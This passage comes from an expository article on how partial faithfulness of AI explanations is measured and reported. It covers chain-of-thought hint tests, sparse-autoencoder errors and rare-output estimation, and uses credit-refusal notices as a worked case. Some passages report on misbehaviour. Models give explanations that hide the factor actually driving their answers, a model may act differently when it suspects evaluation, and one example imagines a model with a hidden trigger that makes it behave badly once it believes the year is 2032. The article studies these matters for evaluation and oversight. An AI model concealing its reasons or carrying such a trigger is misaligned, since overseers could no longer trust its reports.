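METR also had another model, o3, read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The chance that a single flag is correct depends on how often runs use clues. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs use a clue. o3 flags about 99 of these and 376 of the others, so only 21% of its flags are correct. If it doesn't flag a run, the chance that the run used a clue is less than one in 10,000.

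### A positive average with misleading exceptions

Hint tests become less informative when models ignore the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends these tests but quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids hints altogether and measures how much a model's explanations help five other models predict its answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

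(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, for a score of 9.55/27.5 = 34.7%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Yet for the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

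The average also varies by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so its explanations made predictions worse. The researchers describe their score as an average-case measure that may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical.

### Correlating mentions with effects

Another approach checks whether explanations mention influential factors more often than unimportant ones. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, insert a random word into a question and measure the impact on the model's answer probabilities:

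impact = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers y,

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. For example, calling some horses "joyous" had an impact of 0.7 on whether a model thought that they were scrawny. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across many insertions, between the impact and whether the new explanation mentions the word.

An earlier test counted only how often explanations mention the words that change the answer. An explanation that repeats the whole question would get a perfect score on that test without revealing which words mattered. The table shows how much the two scores can differ for Llama 2 70B.

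| Task | Answer-changing words mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How two sentences are related | 70.7% | 0.41 |
| Commonsense questions | 75.9% | 0.08 |
| Which sentence makes no sense | 30.0% | 0.17 |

The explanations for commonsense questions have the best mention rate but the worst correlation, because they tend to repeat much of the question.

The correlation has its own weakness, which is that it depends on what share of the inserted words change the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a study of 75 models. Suppose explanations mention 90% of the words that change the answer and 10% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.80. If only 1.4% do, as the team found for one model on a nonsense-spotting task, it falls to 0.30.

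Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a score that uses only the two mention rates. They ask for explanations of different lengths, plot one rate against the other, and measure the area under the curve, where 0.5 means no information and 1 is perfect. Larger models scored higher within each family.

This is a fairer way to compare models, but someone reading one explanation still needs to know how often factors affect the answer. In the example, if half of all insertions change the answer, a word that the explanation mentions has a 90% chance of having changed it. If only 1.4% of insertions do, the chance is 11%. Siegel and colleagues also warn that tests on ordinary tasks may overstate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would disapprove of.

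### Scores for a single question

Matton and colleagues score each question separately, then average the scores over a dataset. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's wealth, and rewrites the question to change or remove each one. A concept's effect is the average KL divergence between the tested model's answers to the rewritten and original questions. The question's score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept.

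The loan model shows how the two levels can differ. Suppose the lender explains every approval with "income and debt". For each approved applicant, we change one feature at a time, record whether the decision changes, and correlate the results with the features the explanation names.

| Approved applicant (all have a high income) | Changes that reverse the approval | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, without both a long history and a job (three kinds) | income, debt | 1 |
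| Low debt, long history, job | income | 0.58 |
| High debt, long history, job | income, history, employment | −0.58 |

If the five kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 0.60, although the explanation is badly wrong for the last one.

Matton and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o. Its faithfulness score averaged 0.56 across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, but was −0.34 on a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth and always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect.

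Such scores are uncertain because each question contains only a few concepts. The 90% interval for the bake-sale question runs from −0.92 to 0.28. To reduce the uncertainty, the method estimates all the questions together and assumes that their scores are similar, so each question's score depends partly on the average. As expected, the reported score for the bake-sale question is closer to the average than the −0.50 given by a plain correlation of its published figures.

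A good score on an individual question doesn't guarantee faithful explanations either. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question because its explanations cited the men's tasks, which did influence its answers. But they almost never mentioned wealth, which had the second-largest effect.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by labelling individual pieces of reasoning. Two experts judged more than 1,000 of them, and the team tested 11 automatic detectors against these labels. The best detector overall was a language model that assessed the reasoning as a whole. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most unfaithful reasoning with few false alarms, ranged from 42 to 79 out of 100, depending on the model and task.

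The labels are based on visible signs such as skipped steps and contradictions, so fluent reasoning that leaves out the real cause, like GPT-3.5's explanations about the nurses, could be labeled faithful.

### What would justify the step from a rate to a case

One justification would be a calibrated score for each explanation, meaning that explanations scored 90% are right 90% of the time. But calibration alone is not enough. The lender could score every explanation 95%, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 decisions. Yet the 100 people who ask would be misled, because the explanations they get are right only 60% of the time. A useful score has to separate reliable explanations from unreliable ones, and testers have to check its calibration on the kinds of cases people ask about.

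A model's reported confidence in its answer may help a little in judging a single explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 points at medium confidence and 4.5 at low. The pattern was clearer for Claude Opus 4.5, with gains of 16.8, 8.9 and 2.9 points, but inconsistent in smaller models. Models reported low confidence in only about 2% of cases. These gains are averages for each group, and turning them into the probability that a given explanation is right would require further testing.

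When the conditions under which explanations tend to be unfaithful are known, a user can also replace the overall rate with the rate for similar cases. In the data from Shen and colleagues, the reasoning was unfaithful for 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. On biology questions, it was unfaithful for 20% of familiar kinds of problem and 74% of unfamiliar ones. The rate for a narrower group is more relevant to the case, but each group needs enough tests of its own. Users rarely have such figures. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate and report faithfulness in different ways.

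A user can sometimes test a single explanation directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose edits to the input that would change their own answers, then ran the edits to check. Larger models did better, gaining about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. But a user who can run the edit doesn't need this average. If the edit changes the answer, that confirms the change matters, though other factors may matter too.

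In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate a more thorough investigation. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names caused the mistake in this case, regardless of how often the investigator succeeds in others. A full investigation includes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars.

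Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established. The experiments test claims about behaviour and don't show how the model computes its answer. Some explanations, such as the claim that a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being evaluated, can't be tested cleanly this way. For these, researchers have to rely on tools that read the model's internal activity. Three such tools had helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but none improved predictions about the naturally occurring behaviours in this study.

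## Whether the unexplained part is noise or mechanism

Tools that read a model's internal activity leave some of it unexplained. When an explanation scores 95%, researchers understand nearly everything about the model if the other 5% is unstructured noise. If that 5% contains a mechanism, they understand much less and may have missed the most important part.

The two-feature loan rule has a fidelity of 93.75%, and its errors all come from a mechanism it omits, the second route to approval. The rule would have the same fidelity to a model that followed it but reversed one decision in 16 at random. But if every applicant had a high income, high debt, a long history and a job, the rule would still be right about roughly 15 in 16 of the random model's decisions, but wrong about all of the loan model's.

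### Assuming the worst

Researchers who don't know what the unexplained part contains have to make an assumption about it. In a proof, they assume the unexplained contributions combine as badly as possible. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions to a network's output, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and the network gives a wrong answer if they add up to −0.5 or less. In the worst case they add up to −1, so a proof can't rule out a wrong answer. If each sign is an independent coin toss, the chance of −0.5 or less is about one in 3.5 million. But if a hidden mechanism gives all 100 contributions the same sign, and that sign is negative half the time, the network is wrong half the time.

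Multiplication makes the problem worse. Suppose two numbers are each within 1 of 100. If they are 101 and 99, their product is 9,999, which is only 1 away from 10,000. But someone who knows only the size of each error has to allow for 101 × 101 = 10,201, which is off by 201.

Gross and colleagues met this problem in their small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of learned numbers. Replacing the product of these tables with its strongest pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each table separately, they had to allow for the worst combination of errors. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Multiplying out the full tables would avoid this, but it takes more computation.

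A part of a network that barely affects its answers can still greatly weaken a guarantee about its accuracy. In these networks, the direct path from the last number to the output has a negligible effect on the answers. When the team simplified this path and bounded the leftover error carefully, they could guarantee an average accuracy of 63%. With a cruder bound on the same error, they could guarantee only about 0.0003%.

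Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a network. They suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption and giving heuristic guarantees for the typical case instead.

### Assuming independence

ARC favours this approach because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. In its heuristic explanations, ARC assumes there is no structure until somebody points some out. For example, someone who treats the digits of π as random will estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, without having to prove that the digits follow no pattern. For the same transformers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven lower bounds did. Unlike those bounds, however, an estimate can be too high.

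*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this default. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites an earlier argument for it, made by Tao in 2012, that two quantities should count as independent unless there is a good reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a lender knows that half of all applicants have a long history and half have a job, but not how many have both. Income and debt are independent of these and of each other. The share with both could be anything from 0% to 50%, so the lender can prove only that the loan model approves between 25% and 37.5% of applicants. If the lender presumes that having a long history and having a job are independent, it estimates that 25% of applicants have both and that the model approves 31.25%. If the lender then learns that applicants with a long history are more likely to have a job, it raises its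 estimate of the approval rate.

An estimate that changes in this way can mislead if people mention only the correlations that push it in one direction. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any formal method can accept sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

Causal scrubbing relies on a similar default. When a model stores several concepts in the same neurons, the concepts interfere with one another. To test an explanation of such a model, the Redwood team rewrites the model as parts with clear meanings plus an error term, and takes the error term from other inputs chosen at random. Each input then gets the wrong error, but the error's average effect stays about the same. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the team warns that this works only if the error is "actually unstructured". If the model compensates for the interference, the explanation has to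 describe how.

For example, suppose one part of a model adds a point to the interest rate for half of all applicants and subtracts a point for the rest, and a later part reverses the change, so the final rates are correct. If a tester replaces each applicant's adjustment in the first part with a random applicant's, the adjustment will be wrong half the time, and each wrong adjustment will put the final rate off by two points. The average error rises from zero to one point, which shows that the adjustment was not noise.

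### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can subtract the reconstruction from the model's activity and study the difference, called the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the errors of 329 autoencoders in three language models, using a weighted sum of the model's activity values. This would not work if the errors were noise unrelated to the activity.

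The formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, so part of the error is systematic. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this part, although the autoencoders' reconstructions were about 10% too small. If the autoencoders simply shrank everything they reconstruct, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activity, and it mostly didn't. Engels and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders fail to learn large parts of what the model represents linearly.

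Later work supports this conclusion. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text alone. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variation than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size, and a linear formula could predict less of the remaining error. Some of the gain may reflect the uniform format of the medical questions, but at least part of the general autoencoders' error was structure they could have learned. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second autoencoder on the first one's errors to pick up the features it missed.

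The part of the error that no linear formula predicts is harder to interpret, because it could be structure that the model represents in a more complicated way or something that the autoencoder introduces. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small and don't show that the nonlinear part is noise. Both parts also harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

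### Do larger dictionaries remove the error?

Larger autoencoders leave less error overall than smaller ones, but they reconstruct mostly the same words poorly. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary of features grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. In other layers, it fell somewhat.

Some features are missing because they are rare. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might find the rest, or it might use its extra features on concepts that vary continuously, like positions on a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain that an autoencoder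 can keep reducing its error by assigning more features to small arcs of the same circle instead of learning a rare concept.

In their model, the i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. If β is less than α, the number of concepts found by a dictionary of N features grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 46 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features found only three million. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real autoencoders behave like this. Extra features soon stopped helping when they used circles whose points also varied in distance from the centre, so the problem may not arise in practice.

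Low error does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three found only three features. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore miss a mechanism even in the part of the variation it explains, as well as in the part it leaves unexplained.

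### How much the errors matter

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This seemed to show that the reconstruction errors were unusually damaging.

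But real activity varies more in some directions than in others, so a random direction is not a fair comparison. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of artificial activity patterns with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction. Changes of equal size in these directions generally had effects similar to those of the autoencoders' errors, though the match varied between layers. These errors therefore matter about as much as ordinary variation in the model's activity.

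*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary case study, examines what the errors do when the language model Gemma 2 2B has to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the final two layers, cut the faithfulness score from 1 to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Those later features apparently depend on the errors.

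Another possibility is that removing the errors puts the later layers into states they never normally encounter. But inserting the errors from a sentence that calls for the other verb form also pushed the model towards that form, so the errors carry some information about the sentence, and losing that information may contribute too.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that small changes to real activity have little effect on the model's output, but activity assembled from an autoencoder's features lacks this stability. A list of active features may therefore omit structure in how the features combine, even if every feature on it is correct.

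### What would settle the question for one model

A researcher can show that a remainder has structure by finding a pattern in it. If the loan rule's exceptions were spread evenly over the 16 kinds of applicant, the chance that five randomly chosen exceptions would all be of the same kind would be one in 65,536, so five matching exceptions would be strong evidence of a mechanism. The name-completion circuit's failures on sentences about kisses and necklaces are a similar clue.

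Swapping remainders between inputs is a more direct test. If the remainder is noise, the swap should leave average performance about the same and carry no information from one input to the other. If the swap makes the model give the other input's answer, as it partly did with the verbs, the remainder contains part of the mechanism. The researcher should repeat the test on unusual inputs, where the remainder may be larger. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that autoencoders often make larger errors on text unlike their training data.

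No number of failed searches can prove that the unexplained part is noise. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, follow fixed rules, but their outputs look random when tested. A thorough search that finds nothing can still make a mechanism less likely, especially one that affects many inputs.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

For a mechanism that acts on very few inputs, researchers can use low-probability estimation, a method for estimating how often a model produces a specified kind of output that is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. For a yes/no explanation, the rare event could be a disagreement between the explanation and the model, and its probability would then be the expected error.

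In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. They chose next words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. They ran each model more than four billion times on each type of input to find the true probabilities.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which the event is more common than in the real distribution p, then weights each input by p/q to correct for this. Suppose an explanation is wrong about one of 1,048,576 equally likely loan applicants. If the tester makes each of the 20 features match that applicant's 90% of the time, that applicant turns up in about 12% of draws. Each appearance counts as 0.0000078 of a case, so the estimated probability is right on average. But the tester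 first needs some idea of which applicants the explanation might be wrong about.

Wu and Hilton's other main method splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It combines each sample's first part with every other sample's second part. Suppose a rare output requires an unusual value in each part, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs. A sample of 65,536 runs will contain each value six or seven times but probably never both together. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of about one in 100 million. That estimate is right if the parts are independent, but far too high if some mechanism keeps the two values from occurring together.

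Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a method that breaks a rare event into less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For instance, if four steps each have a probability of one in 100, the event has a probability of one in 100 million.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains why ARC still pursues methods that use a model's internals. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input convinces it that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing input, because the model can detect inconsistencies in fake news articles. But by examining the model's internals, they might find that it would behave badly if three particular neurons were active together, even without knowing what would activate each one. An estimate based on that structure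 could reveal the danger before anyone found an input that triggers it.

Hilton's team conjectures that a method based on a model's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. They are studying this in simple networks with random weights.

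## How partial faithfulness can be reported

Researchers can report how far an explanation holds even when they don't know what the unexplained part of the model contains. They have proposed several ways to do this, and each leaves something out.

### Scores and sample sizes

The simplest way to report partial faithfulness is with a score, such as 93.75% agreement. If the developer also names the test and the population, a reader learns how often to expect errors in similar cases, but not which cases will have them. If the population isn't named, even a comparison between methods can mislead. Dasgupta and colleagues split a set of census records into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchor had the highest consistency in the first group (93.4%), and a simplified version of SHAP had the highest in the second (88.5%).

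A few thousand random applicants are enough to estimate the agreement of a single rule. A system that gives different people different explanations can need many more, because a tester can check an explanation's consistency only after it has appeared at least twice. Dasgupta and colleagues compare each sampled person with the others who received the same explanation, and count an explanation that appears only once as a failure. If p_i is the share of people who receive explanation i, then for a sample of n people

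mean squared error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p_i · exp(−(n − 1) · p_i))².

The first term covers random variation, and the second covers explanations that are too rare to check. Each value summed in the second term is at most 1/(2.718 · (n − 1)), so that term is limited even if nobody knows how common each explanation is. For a typical error of five percentage points, about 1,600 people are enough for a system with five explanations, and about 15,900 for one with 2,048. Dasgupta and colleagues' simplified formula is much more conservative and requires about 170,000 people even with five explanations.

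Small samples can make faithfulness scores too low. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 end points served as its own explanation, so its true score was 100%, but the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 90%. An explainer that highlighted every word of a film review scored 0% on samples of 1,000 reviews, because no two reviews, and so no two explanations, were the same. Testers should therefore also report how many explanations appeared only once.

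### Regions of validity

Unlike a rule, a list of weights doesn't show which inputs it covers, and Ribeiro (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, warns that this may lead people to make mistakes. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the widest box around an input in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen threshold. Their algorithm queries the model at points inside a box, then tries a wider box if the explanation meets the threshold at every point, or a narrower one if it fails at any.

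The result is only probably correct. If the explanation fails in a share F of the box, the probability that Q random queries all miss the failures is at most exp(−QF). If it fails in a thousandth of the box, 3,000 queries all miss the failures about 5% of the time. More elaborate versions of the search concentrate on areas where fidelity is already low.

The box has the same width for every feature, so one sensitive feature can make it narrow even if the explanation still holds under large changes in the others. The width also doesn't show what share of real applicants the box contains, so a lender should report that as well.

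### Curves and percentiles

A plot of agreement against explanation size shows how much a longer explanation would improve agreement. For the loan model, agreement rises to 100% at four features. The plot doesn't show which applicants each explanation gets wrong.

Researchers can also miss good options because of how they draw a curve. Many penalize each unit of complexity, or each input left unexplained, and vary the size of the penalty. Suppose that explaining none, half or all of a model's decisions gives error rates of 0%, 6% and 10%. The middle option is best for someone who needs half of the decisions explained, but it is never selected at any penalty size, because explaining none or all of them always gives a lower total of error and penalty. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, construct datasets on which the loss from this effect approaches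 25 percentage points.

A percentile of the error with a confidence level, like those uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated for circuits, gives an upper bound on the error in all but the worst few percent of cases. It doesn't show how large the error is in those remaining cases. It also adds little for yes/no decisions, where every error is either 0 or 1.

### Abstaining from an explanation

Another approach is to explain only the decisions that have a good explanation and to state that the rest have none. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, apply a short list of rules before using an opaque model. If an input meets a rule, that rule determines the decision and explains it. Otherwise, the opaque model decides and the person gets no explanation. Coverage is the share of inputs that the rules decide.

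For the loan model, the list could be "refuse if income is low; otherwise approve if debt is low; otherwise leave it to the model". It covers 12 of the 16 kinds of applicant and is right about all 12. The two-feature rule is right about 15 of the 16, so abstaining on the other four gives up three correct predictions to avoid one mistake.

Frost and colleagues build their list by repeatedly adding the rule with the fewest mistakes per input covered, ignoring rules that cover too few inputs. They prove that if some list of k rules has coverage c and mistake rate b, their algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b on the training data. If the best list has five rules, 80% coverage and 2% mistakes, the guarantee still allows a list with 20 rules, 40% coverage and 8% mistakes. Each new rule may also combine up to k of the original ones,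 so the list can be harder to read than its length suggests.

The results in practice were much better than the guarantee. On average over 13 datasets, the rules covered 68.6% of test cases, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. But coverage ranged from 12.4% for heart disease to 99.9% for a dataset on reoffending, which took 15 rules. Because the rules apply in order, someone who meets only the fifteenth needs to know that the first 14 didn't apply. This problem disappears if only refusals need explaining, since every rule then leads to the same decision.

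Schwartz and colleagues use decision trees instead of lists. One of their trees identifies 200 species of bird from 112 visual concepts and passes difficult images to a neural network. The tree classified 57% of the images itself, and overall accuracy matched that of a standard model that feeds the concepts into a network with about 60,000 parameters. However, another network detects the concepts, and the tree doesn't explain how that network does so.

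These explanations are exact because the rules replace the opaque model wherever they apply, so they don't explain how the original model would have decided those cases. A coverage figure also may not show which people get no explanation. In the loan example, they all have high income and high debt. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may be unsuitable where regulators require explanations for everyone.

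### A full report on the two-feature rule

A lender can combine several of these formats. For the two-feature rule, a full report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Approve if income is high and debt is low |
| Claim | Predicts the model's decisions; does not describe its internal steps |
| Population | 16 kinds of applicant, assumed equally common |
| Test | Compared with the model on all 16 kinds, so no sampling error |
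| Agreement | 15 of 16 (93.75%); "refuse everyone" scores 68.75% |
| Size | One rule with two features; an exact explanation needs four |
| Known exception | High income, high debt, long history and a job: the model approves, the rule refuses |
| Reliability by prediction | Approvals: 4 of 4 correct; refusals: 11 of 12 correct |

The last two rows are the most useful to an applicant. Applicants approved by the rule can rely on it, and those refused can check whether they fit the exception. Naming the exception also lets readers adjust the score for another population, because the error rate always equals the share of applicants who fit the exception.

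Nobody can list every exception for a language model. Instead of a complete check, its developer would have to report a sample size and a margin of error, along with the worst cases a search found and a warning that there may be others.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough. The commentary requires no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four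 are unlikely to help.

An applicant who reads such a notice learns which factors mattered most, but not how much each one mattered or how the lender chose them. The commentary allows various methods. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) proposes a procedure for explaining credit refusals based on complex models. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their predicted log-odds of default among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

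The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose the loan model refuses someone with a high income, high debt and a long history, but no job. The table shows the procedure applied to the yes/no decision.

| Approved reference applicant (high income, long history) | Share due to debt | Share due to employment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no job | 100% | 0% |
| High debt, job | 0% | 100% |
| Low debt, job | 50% | 50% |

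Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the bank's choices can be justified by the purpose of the notices. The CFPB (2023) gave the notices two purposes in a circular that it later withdrew: to prevent discrimination, and to help consumers improve their credit or correct mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the commentary and the second, educational purpose favour a reference close to the approval threshold, since a refused applicant needs to know where they fell short of it. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its example uses a more favourable profile.

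This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because the first two references in the table are each one change away from the refused applicant but produce opposite reasons. Averaging over both would restore the even split.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same problem in a simulation. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency was the main reason for the poor score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with those whose delinquency histories were more similar. The applicant and the model were the same both times, so a notice that doesn't describe the comparison group leaves out a choice that can change the main reason it gives.

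Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove the full 4, and if the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

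Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish their evaluation choices and justify each one.

### Who decides what is sufficient

Someone also has to decide how faithful an explanation must be. Dhurandhar and colleagues leave the fidelity threshold to the user. Frost and colleagues chose their own tolerance, allowing the rules to add at most half a percentage point to the error on validation data. The CFPB commentary sets no numerical threshold.

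Raising a threshold has the drawback that the explanation applies to fewer inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchor on one person's census record with precision thresholds of 50% and 95%. The 50% threshold gave a rule with 95% sufficiency that applied to 7,438 people in the test data, while the 95% threshold gave a rule with 98% sufficiency that applied to 1,690.

A developer knows the consequences of errors best but benefits from a low threshold, while the people affected by them rarely have a say. This is a reason for a regulator, or whoever will rely on the explanation, to set the threshold before the test. They also have to decide which groups it applies to. The two-feature rule passes a 90% threshold for all applicants together, but would fail if the threshold applied to each kind of applicant separately.

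### Whether governance should presume incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang recommend that institutions design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. This would discourage regulators from demanding a complete and readable account of a large language model, since such an account may not exist. But their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave measuring partial ones to future work, so regulators can't use the theorem to tell a nearly complete explanation from a poor one. The assumption also doesn't hold for simple decisions like the loan model's, which one sentence can explain exactly.

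The opposing worry is that developers can excuse bad explanations if everyone expects explanations to be incomplete. Frost and colleagues imagine someone who is refused a loan because of a salary of $15,000, while another applicant with a salary of $10,000 gets one. A lender whose explanations only have to be right 95% of the time can dismiss the second applicant as an exception. Shanklin and colleagues cite a related concern that lenders and other providers can exploit the ambiguity of explanations to choose ones that are hard to contest.

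A lender that reports only 95% agreement between its explanations and its model can attribute any counterexample to the other 5%. Regulators can accept incomplete explanations and still rule out this excuse by requiring developers to state where each explanation fails. If the lender has named its exceptions or the region its rule covers, a counterexample outside those exceptions or inside that region proves the report wrong. For large models, where developers can't list the exceptions, a regulator could instead ask them to abstain from explaining high-stakes decisions that no tested explanation covers. More people would then go without an explanation. Where the law entitles everyone to one, as with US credit refusals, the lender would need a model that it can explain in every case.
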